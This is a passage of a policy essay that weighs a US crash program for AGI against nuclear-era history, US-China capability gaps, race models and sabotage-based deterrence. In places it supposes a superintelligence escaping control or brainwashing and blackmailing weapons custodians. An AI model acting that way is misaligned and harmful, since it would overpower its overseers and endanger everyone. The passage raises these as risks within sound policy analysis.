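These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Leffler's evidence shows that the monopoly helped the United States protect and strengthen its own side, while Bundy and Holloway mostly describe its failure to win concessions from the Soviet Union. A country that fears attack could reasonably want the benefit Leffler describes. But that benefit is much less than a decisive strategic advantage, and the United States kept protecting Western Europe with nuclear weapons long after the monopoly ended.

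The monopoly also ended sooner than most people who relied on it expected. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years, which was about right. Groves suggested it might take as long as 20 years. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

Soviet spies helped shorten the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon was nearly a copy. Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, which implies that perfect security would have extended the monopoly to five or six years. The monopoly would still have ended, because Soviet physicists were able to design a bomb themselves.

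American officials found out quickly that the monopoly had ended. Aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test, although some senior officials refused to believe the result until they saw more evidence. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that a comparable means of detection is unlikely when the first superintelligence appears. Neither side may be able to tell when the other has crossed the threshold, and a government may take some time to recognize that its own system has, during which it could hardly exploit a decisive advantage.

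The United States built the first nuclear weapons and was the only country to have them for four years, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union, its main rival. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, suggests that it might have done so by building bombs as fast as it could and then threatening, or carrying out, a strike on any Soviet nuclear program. Harmon's figures make this look difficult, because the United States would have needed far more bombs than it had, and by the time it had them, the Soviet Union had some too.

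### What self-improvement would change

An atomic bomb can't design a better bomb, but an AGI might design a better AGI. Bostrom's case for expecting a decisive advantage rests on this difference. He puts it as a simple ratio:

*rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the AI more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve further. The effort grows slowly while people do most of the work. Once the AI does most of it, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next, so progress speeds up unless further improvement gets harder just as fast.

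Whether the leader ends up dominant then depends on how far behind the runner-up is and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to something far greater. Bostrom looked at earlier races for strategic technologies, including the atomic bomb and space launches, and found that the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. If the change to superintelligence takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. For durations in between, either outcome is possible.

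A rough calculation shows why he takes short leads seriously. If Chinese developers were six months behind on the same path and self-improving AI sped up progress tenfold, they would still be six months behind by the calendar, but the American system would be ahead by what used to be five years' progress. The gap would close again if progress slowed, for instance if both countries ran out of computing power. To make the lead last, the leader would have to use those six months to hold its rival back.

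The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* puts the length of the winner's monopoly at "near infinity", but a rival that is six months behind does not stop work because someone else has finished. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats the question of whether a lead would last as open. One view is that rivals will copy and invest until they catch up, as they have with earlier technologies that changed whole economies, and that only the speed is in doubt. The other is that AGI will let the leader entrench its position permanently. RAND criticizes both sides for relying mostly on intuition, with no common way to tell a temporary advantage from a self-reinforcing one.

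Rendall and colleagues think the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of self-improvement. They also note the skeptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

Experience with earlier technologies supports the skeptics. The Modern War Institute essay draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that inventions with many uses, such as electricity, take decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb them often matters more than having invented them. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that armed forces need models they have tested and built into working systems, so the advantage may go to the country that fields AI fastest, even if another country has a better model.

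These delays matter more for hardware, such as drones and missile interceptors, than for software, because an AI could write and test an attack on a computer network without waiting for a factory. If AGI does bring a sudden military advantage, it would most likely come from cyberattacks.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

A cyberattack or a swarm of drones would bring dominance over China only if it neutralized China's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could find and disable them. If he is right, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the first country to have superintelligence would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex its neighbors.

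James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that being first wins. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by RAND, he argues that people misunderstand what nuclear weapons changed. Their destructive power matters less than a country's ability to use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country could not have held off a determined great power without a strong ally. Now it can, and America's thousands of extra warheads make little difference.

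Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent.

To undo this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. For a first strike, the attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried store at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, with equipment and people that nobody could test together beforehand. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could work out the odds of success. The rival could make the problem harder by adding decoys. If AI made submarines easy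 to detect at sea, China could keep its missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, where submarine-hunting ships couldn't reach them.

A cyberattack might disable the systems that send launch orders. But Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defenders recovered. Countries can also isolate these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now.

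He thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. New missiles can change course at random, and a computer can't predict those changes without information it doesn't have. Even if a shield stopped every missile, a rival could smuggle small bombs into the country ahead of time, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon admits that all these precautions would fail against an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. He also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. On that assumption, no defense is possible, and racing makes little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

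Rendall and colleagues find this too dismissive. A threat can be probable even if it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a country to gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence that deterrence will hold, but it doesn't justify confidence that deterrence will fail, as premise 2 requires.

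Speed is a more practical problem for Fearon, because most of his countermeasures take time. Navies would need years to move submarines into lakes or build new missiles, and if a leader went from parity to dominance in six months, its rival might have none of this ready. Fearon accepts that time lags could matter in conventional war, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberattack might greatly help an attacker, at least at first. China could, for example, use better targeting to knock out American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. For nuclear forces, he relies more on what countries already have. The submarines at sea today were designed to survive a surprise attack, and even if some were destroyed, attacking China or the United States would still be a disaster for the attacker.

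Fearon's argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons. Most countries have none, and AGI might let its owner dominate them. It might also make a country so wealthy that others depended on it, without any use of force. Fearon claims that this wealth would not let the country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and fear of such a conquest gives the case for a crash program most of its urgency.

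*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion by examining how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. It finds that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The word "automatically" leaves room for a government to gain dominance by using AGI well, but a crash program to acquire AGI would only be the first step.

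Even if Fearon is right, China's leaders may not be reassured, and they could act on their fears. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, starts from the premise that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to end its time as a great power, or even bring down the Communist Party. The paper collects arguments for and against this premise.

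### How long AI leads last in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index of ability. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The United States has therefore stayed ahead for years, but it has held each new level of ability alone for much less time than the 49 months its atomic monopoly lasted.

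Estimates of how far China trailed the US in AI in 2026 vary with the test used and who ran it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro at the level of an American model released eight months earlier, and found that the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports this result with some suspicion, noting that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap and that a government center may have a political agenda.

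In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica guessed that Chinese models might be only two or three months behind. An unnamed Anthropic executive had put the gap at six to 12 months that week, according to Guancha's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the longer figure, and Stoica co-founded a company that ranks models.

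The most recently measured lag is also among the shortest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that models with downloadable weights take to match a private model's earlier score. On 3 December, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177, so at least one rich American company trailed the best Chinese lab. On a different index, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the Kimi model 11 to 12 points below the best private models.

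Such figures understate how far behind the followers are, for two reasons. First, developers can prepare for public tests, knowingly or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to 10 months on tests with private questions. Second, nearly all these measurements cover only models that people outside the lab can use, and a company may have a better one in-house.

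The gap also widens and narrows as companies release new models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes it as resetting with every release cycle, and puts the delay at about 4.4 months when measured by the length of task a model can handle. A single month's figure can therefore mislead. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 9% behind in May 2026 and 6% behind in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), but the change reflects release dates more than the balance of power.

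An average over many abilities can also hide a large gap in the most important one. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that when British and American government testers compared models on cyberattack in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%. If AGI would first bring a military advantage in cyberattack, the American lead is more useful than the general indexes suggest.

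The measurements put the best released Chinese models three to nine months behind. This gap is too short to support a claim of lasting dominance by itself, but it is long enough to matter if Bostrom is right about how quickly an AGI could improve itself. The measurements therefore can't settle the argument between him and the skeptics. They do count against Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a two-year lead for safety, because no such lead exists.

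American and Chinese companies also dispute why the gap is so short. One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, and Anthropic made similar accusations in February 2026 against the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. American critics conclude that Chinese labs depend on the companies they copy. Others reply that distillation is a standard technique, which American labs use on their own models, and that Chinese researchers have published important new methods.

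How long an American lead in AGI might last depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from copying American companies. The more of that progress copying explains, the more those companies could lengthen their lead by blocking it, and the harder it would be for Chinese labs to overtake them. Chips probably matter as well. EconoTimes reports that American limits on computing power could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. The United States can try to block copying and limit China's access to computing power without a crash program.

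A lab that reached AGI first could stop distillation entirely by letting nobody outside use the system, but it would lose the sales that pay for its computers. Theft would still be a risk, and some of the analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think it could make any advantage short-lived. For an army or a whole economy to gain from AGI, many people would also have to use it, and each user would give rivals another way to learn from it.

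## Whether a rival is racing and how a crash program would change the race

The third premise of the case for a crash program is that a rival, China, is trying to reach AGI first. If it is, even a few months' lead could matter. The physicists who first urged work on an atomic bomb feared that Germany was trying to build one first. Their fear was reasonable but mistaken, and the Allies did not learn this until late in the war.

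### The German bomb program

The German army began work on uranium in 1939, before Roosevelt's uranium committee had spent any money. Early in 1942 the army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and it passed the research to a civilian council. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible but would take years. Speer funded work on a reactor instead. When the US Army began America's crash program two months later by setting up the Manhattan Engineer District, Germany had already given up on a wartime bomb.

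German physicists never got a reactor to work. Their last attempt, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in the spring of 1945, fell short of the self-sustaining chain reaction that Enrico Fermi's team had achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

The Americans had little good information about the German bomb program until late 1943, when Groves set up an intelligence group to gather it. The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, a chemist who spied for them while working for a scientific publisher in Germany. By the end of that year, the British had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. Groves still warned Eisenhower that the Germans might spread radioactive poisons on the Normandy beaches, and he sent soldiers and scientists into Europe behind the advancing armies to seize laboratories, papers and physicists. In November and December 1944, this mission, code-named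 Alsos, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was still at the experimental stage.

Work at Los Alamos did not slow down even though Germany was close to defeat and it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. The physics magazine CERN Courier describes a race against the clock to assemble the bombs, and says it is remarkable how few people there asked whether they should continue. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, did leave. According to the Nuclear Museum, he finally decided to go when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their program. He recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

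By then, officials had reasons unrelated to Germany to continue the project. The United States was still fighting Japan, the Army had paid for most of the factories, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. An AI program that began as a precaution against China could likewise continue after the original reason for it was gone. Anyone who proposes such a program as a precaution should say beforehand what evidence would justify ending it, which the commission did not do.

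### The missile gap

Critics of the commission's proposal have compared it to the "missile gap", a later American mistake about a rival. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence officers estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. Spy planes had found hardly any missile sites, but they had covered only part of the country, so people who believed in the gap could suppose the missiles were elsewhere. Satellites began to photograph much more of the country in August 1960. In September 1961 intelligence officers lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

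The United States kept building anyway, and by 1967 it had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which was now far behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then built long-range ones in large numbers, overtaking the United States around 1970. Historians give several reasons for the Soviet buildup, including the humiliation over Cuba. But the false estimate helped to start the American buildup when the Soviet force it was meant to counter barely existed.

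Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, which gave Americans a reason to believe in them. Chinese leaders have made no comparable boast about AGI, but their silence is only weak evidence that they aren't racing. Stalin did not announce his bomb in advance, and in 1949 the CIA's best guess of when he would have one was about four years too late. American intelligence has overestimated some rivals and underestimated others, so its past errors are no guide to which mistake to expect with China.

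### China's aims

American Affairs, a policy journal, calls it "beyond dispute" that Beijing wants to lead in AI. But it argues that Americans measure the contest by model scores, data centers and the date of AGI, while the Chinese measure success differently.

China's official plans fit that description. A 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan added targets for the uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets without AGI. Chan, who told Congress that AGI was not the policymakers' goal, described an effort that covers every layer of the industry, from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications.

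Some Chinese companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder has called it the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* acknowledges such statements but finds Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole more interested in making models efficient and getting people to use them.

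Spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. But a budget's size is poor evidence of its purpose. One bank's forecast of $98 billion for Chinese AI spending in 2025 is about 0.5% of China's GDP, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's share of US GDP in its peak year. Most of that money, like most of the American money, pays for ordinary business.

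In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) looked for other signs of a race between states and found few. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many of their best models. In October 2026, writing with Matthew Rendall, they saw no more evidence of a race than before. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They suggest that some of these actors believe the story, while others, including technology companies that lobby against regulation, may be exaggerating the threat.

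The best opposing argument is that China could change its mind, and that by building its own chips, power stations and models for commercial reasons, it is already assembling most of what a crash program would need. Its modest spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese approach to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's priorities, and those constraints could ease. Researchers also move less freely than they did. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A secret program would also be designed to leave little evidence for outsiders to find.

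American Affairs offers a different reading, that China's leaders sincerely prefer to spread AI through the economy. While chips are scarce, China would behave much the same under either reading. If it had plenty of chips and still declined to put them into a few enormous models, that would support the American Affairs reading.

The publication of the commission's call for a Manhattan Project was a small test of how Chinese officials would respond. Beijing has announced no AGI program in reply. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang instead proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. This is mildly reassuring, but Congress never funded the American program, so China had only a recommendation to react to.

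The evidence supports a weaker premise than the one advocates of a crash program use. A Chinese company might reach AGI first, since the best ones are only months behind and some are openly trying to build it. But nobody has shown that the Chinese state is running a crash program, and the public evidence leans against it. Limits on chips and better protection against theft would slow a Chinese company whether or not its government cared about AGI, but an American crash program might give that government a reason to care.

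### The security dilemma and Flyorov's journals

According to the fourth premise, a state program would raise the odds that the United States wins, with acceptable drawbacks. That depends on how China responds. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and neither side can tell whether the other is preparing to attack or to defend. Each side then assumes the worst and arms, which confirms the other's fears.

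AI fits the second condition well. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix will also find them for an attacker. In a chapter of the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps adds that rivals can count missiles but can't easily assess progress in AI, which is mostly in code, data and private computing clusters. Companies also own much of this work, and their plans may differ from their government's, so a foreign government could mistake a company's decision for official policy and become alarmed.

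American officials might sincerely regard a crash program as a precaution. But its advocates have said publicly that the winner could disable the loser's nuclear weapons and keep its supremacy forever. A Chinese planner would have to take that seriously even if he thought it unlikely.

Secrecy may not solve this problem, because it can give a program away. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

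Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so Flyorov's letter was not Stalin's only warning, and historians disagree about how much it mattered. The Soviet government restarted uranium research that September. Szilard's campaign for secrecy had kept a useful measurement from the Germans, but it also allowed Flyorov, in Voronezh, to infer correctly from the missing papers that the project existed.

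A halt in publication would reveal less today, because leading American labs already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. But a government project like the one Aschenbrenner describes would still be hard to hide, because it would move hundreds of well-known researchers to a secure site and buy chips and electricity on a vast scale. Chinese analysts could see that the project had started without learning how close it was to finishing, and might well overestimate its progress.

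### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first country to have superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If so, an American project threatens China's survival, and China has good reason to stop it before it finishes, by sabotage, cyberattack or even a limited military strike.

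In their view, the United States could avoid that danger in only three ways, none of them attractive. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide the project, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be very close and leave no spare time for safety.

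If Chinese spies can steal the project's results, the American lead shrinks, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the first assumption increases the danger of losing control of superintelligence, though they take no position on how likely that loss is. A system that could overpower every army would be catastrophic if it escaped. And a lead would probably be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which is also when researchers would have the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a controlled system could threaten the democracy that some people want to protect by winning the race, because the few people in charge of it would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

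The argument works only against people who accept both assumptions. Someone who wants AGI for economic growth and expects rivals to follow within a year can reject the first, as can anyone who agrees with James Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. But rejecting it means giving up the most urgent reason for a crash program.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to picture either country risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. The danger would grow if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. They also stress a more familiar route to war, a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A race would raise the stakes of any such crisis.

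Their simplest objection is that entering a race doesn't guarantee winning it. If China is not yet racing, an American program meant to beat it might cause it to start.

### What kind of game it is

Whether the two countries could both hold back depends on which outcome each would most prefer. People who think a race is inevitable usually have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) models the choice this way and finds that incentives will favor acceleration until countries have a way to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers.

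Katzke and Futerman propose a trust dilemma instead, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and change the scores in two steps. They first lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and then lower the value of racing alone because a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates think. Here are the scores for one country, with higher numbers better:

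| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma (Manhattan Trap) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (the racing view) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After both changes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Given the trust dilemma's numbers, each country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

The last row supports restraint much less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. They are right that racing no longer beats holding back against a restrained rival, since both now score 3. But racing still scores better against a rival that races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further argument that cooperation would bring other benefits, such as shared safety research. If those benefits raised the score for mutual restraint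 from 3 to 4, a country should hold back whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same.

They warn readers to take only the order of the scores seriously. They also leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, but they reply that no such certainty exists and that one side's decision to race makes the other's more likely. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), including Dung, use their own mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

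The models differ mainly in the score given to racing alone and winning. Katzke and Futerman give it 2 out of 10 because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or tyranny. A president who expects the winner to take everything would score it much higher and so face a prisoner's dilemma. The trust dilemma is therefore best read as describing the choice leaders would face if they took the dangers seriously. Katzke and Futerman come close to saying this when they call political will a bigger obstacle to an agreement than technology.

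### Whether speed could make things safer

Aschenbrenner answers that a long lead would give the United States time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use the time that way, and see little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration.

Supporters of racing also argue that researchers need powerful AI to study before they can learn to control it, so slowing down would delay safety work as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before a more dangerous one replaces it. They would study the same systems but learn less from each. Tests that show a system is dangerous are also of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping.

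Sarah Kreps defends speed on more unusual grounds. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments know something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union's uncertainty about each other contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through that period quickly would leave less time for a fatal misjudgment. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to work out how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade.

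Her argument depends on enough openness for governments and rival companies to follow one another's progress, for example through published test results or records of how much computing power developers use. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a "secret weapon" that rewards the first to build it. A program modeled on the Manhattan Project would supply the speed without the openness, which by her reasoning is close to the worst combination.

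The benefit of a crash program also depends on how long AGI would take without one. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, and on that timeline, cutting decades of uncertainty to a few years would be a real gain. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, predicted in the same Perry World House collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, a crash program could save little time.

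Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, and some of his evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that lets them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies that used to hold back a finished model for months now often give outside testers days or weeks. He accepts that this is partly because testing has become more practiced, but thinks competition also explains part of it. A government program might escape commercial pressure, but it would be under pressure from China instead.

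### How bad losing would have to be

The fifth premise is that a rival's victory would be bad enough to justify the risks that remain. Katzke and Futerman recount that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project, later described a discussion of whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race would make the opposite choice and accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

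Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might decide to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build it and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Most people would not equate the two, and the decision can change if Chinese dominance is less bad than extinction. Suppose a safe American success, or a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, scores 1 and extinction scores 0. If China has the same 90% chance of keeping control, going ahead makes sense only if a Chinese victory without loss of control scores below about 0.56.

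A crash program changes both the odds of winning and the odds of keeping control, so the calculation has to include both. The numbers in this example are invented. A controlled victory for the home side scores 1, loss of control scores 0, and a controlled victory for the rival scores *v*. Without a program, the home side comes first with probability 0.7, and whoever wins keeps control with probability 0.9. A program raises the chance of coming first to 0.8, but the hurry lowers the chance of control. The table shows how likely each outcome is if control holds with probability 0.80 or 0.88.

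| Outcome | No program | Program, control 0.80 | Program, control 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled home victory | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.704 |
| Controlled rival victory | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.176 |
| Loss of control | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

With control at 0.80, the program is better when 0.64 + 0.16*v* is greater than 0.63 + 0.27*v*, which requires *v* to be below about 0.09. The home side would have to consider a rival's victory almost as bad as losing control altogether. With control at 0.88, the threshold rises to about 0.79, so the program is better even if the home side considers a rival's victory only moderately worse than its own.

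The threshold moves so far because of the first row. When the chance of keeping control is 0.80, the program makes the home side more likely to come first, but so many of those victories end in loss of control that the chance of a controlled one rises by only one percentage point. At 0.88, it rises by more than seven. The program reduces the chance of a controlled rival victory by similar amounts, 11 points at 0.80 and about nine at 0.88. If the chance of keeping control fell below about 0.79, the program would be a mistake even for someone who considered a rival's victory as bad as extinction.

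An eight-point difference in the chance of control can therefore reverse the advice for most people, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could fall "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible".

The design of a program would also affect the chance of control. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving things as they are. She proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block new training runs, that technical staff as well as leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause, and that the project keep open the option of giving up the race. The commission's proposal included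 none of these rules, but a central program that had them might even be safer than competing companies, in which case the illustration is too pessimistic.

The illustration is also too optimistic because it leaves out the rival's response. If the program provokes China into starting its own, the home side's chance of coming first could stay at 0.7. The program would then be worse for every value of *v* from 0 to 1, even with control at 0.88, because it would add danger without improving that chance.

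In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a well-known model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take over safety, but more care slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and its level of care is the probability that no disaster follows. Enmity is the teams' dislike of losing to one another, and equals 1 − *v* in the illustration.

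With two teams that know each other's skill, the leader can afford only as much care as will keep the other from cutting corners to overtake it. That amount is:

*leader's care = lead ÷ enmity*

with a maximum of 1. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and each side considers the other's victory as bad as disaster, enmity is 1 and the leader's care is only 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.25, the same lead allows care of 0.8. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a longer lead can buy safety, but making defeat less frightening can buy it too, and a program that lengthened the lead while increasing the rival's fear could leave the leader no safer.

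The model also predicts that teams take greater risks on average when they know more about one another's abilities, because a team that can see it is slightly behind knows that a little less care would put it in front. The openness Kreps favors might therefore prevent a war that starts from a misjudgment but make a close race more reckless. It would help most between countries that did not regard coming second as a catastrophe.

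## Deterrence, international control and refusal as lessons of the same history

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept the main premise of the case for a crash program, that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other. They use it to argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI. Other writers who take the nuclear comparison just as seriously don't recommend a race either, but they look at different parts of the history, such as the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control or the scientists who objected to the bomb.

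### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that an AI Manhattan Project would work only if China did nothing to stop it. China would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded, and people in China could die along with everyone else if its builders lost control of the system, so Chinese leaders would have good reason to wreck the project before either happened.

They would also have the means. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI labs is lax. The original Manhattan Project was much safer from attack. Its enemies came closest in March 1945, when a balloon launched from Japan happened to hit a power line and briefly shut down the reactors at Hanford.

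Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the standoff they expect mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first. Under MAIM, each government watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to sabotage any that look like a bid for dominance. The sabotage would begin with hidden interference, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, the government could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers, and finally to attacks on targets unconnected with AI.

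*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers. To keep sabotage from turning into war, it proposes that governments tell one another what would provoke an attack, build data centers far from cities, avoid fortifying them heavily, and eventually accept inspections. The hope is that this would hold off a dash for superintelligence for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

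Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel with mutual assured destruction is mainly a teaching aid. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it finished, and they compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. That parallel is closer but gives less reason for confidence. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The program continued, and American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Iran also had little ability to sabotage American laboratories in return, while China has a great deal.

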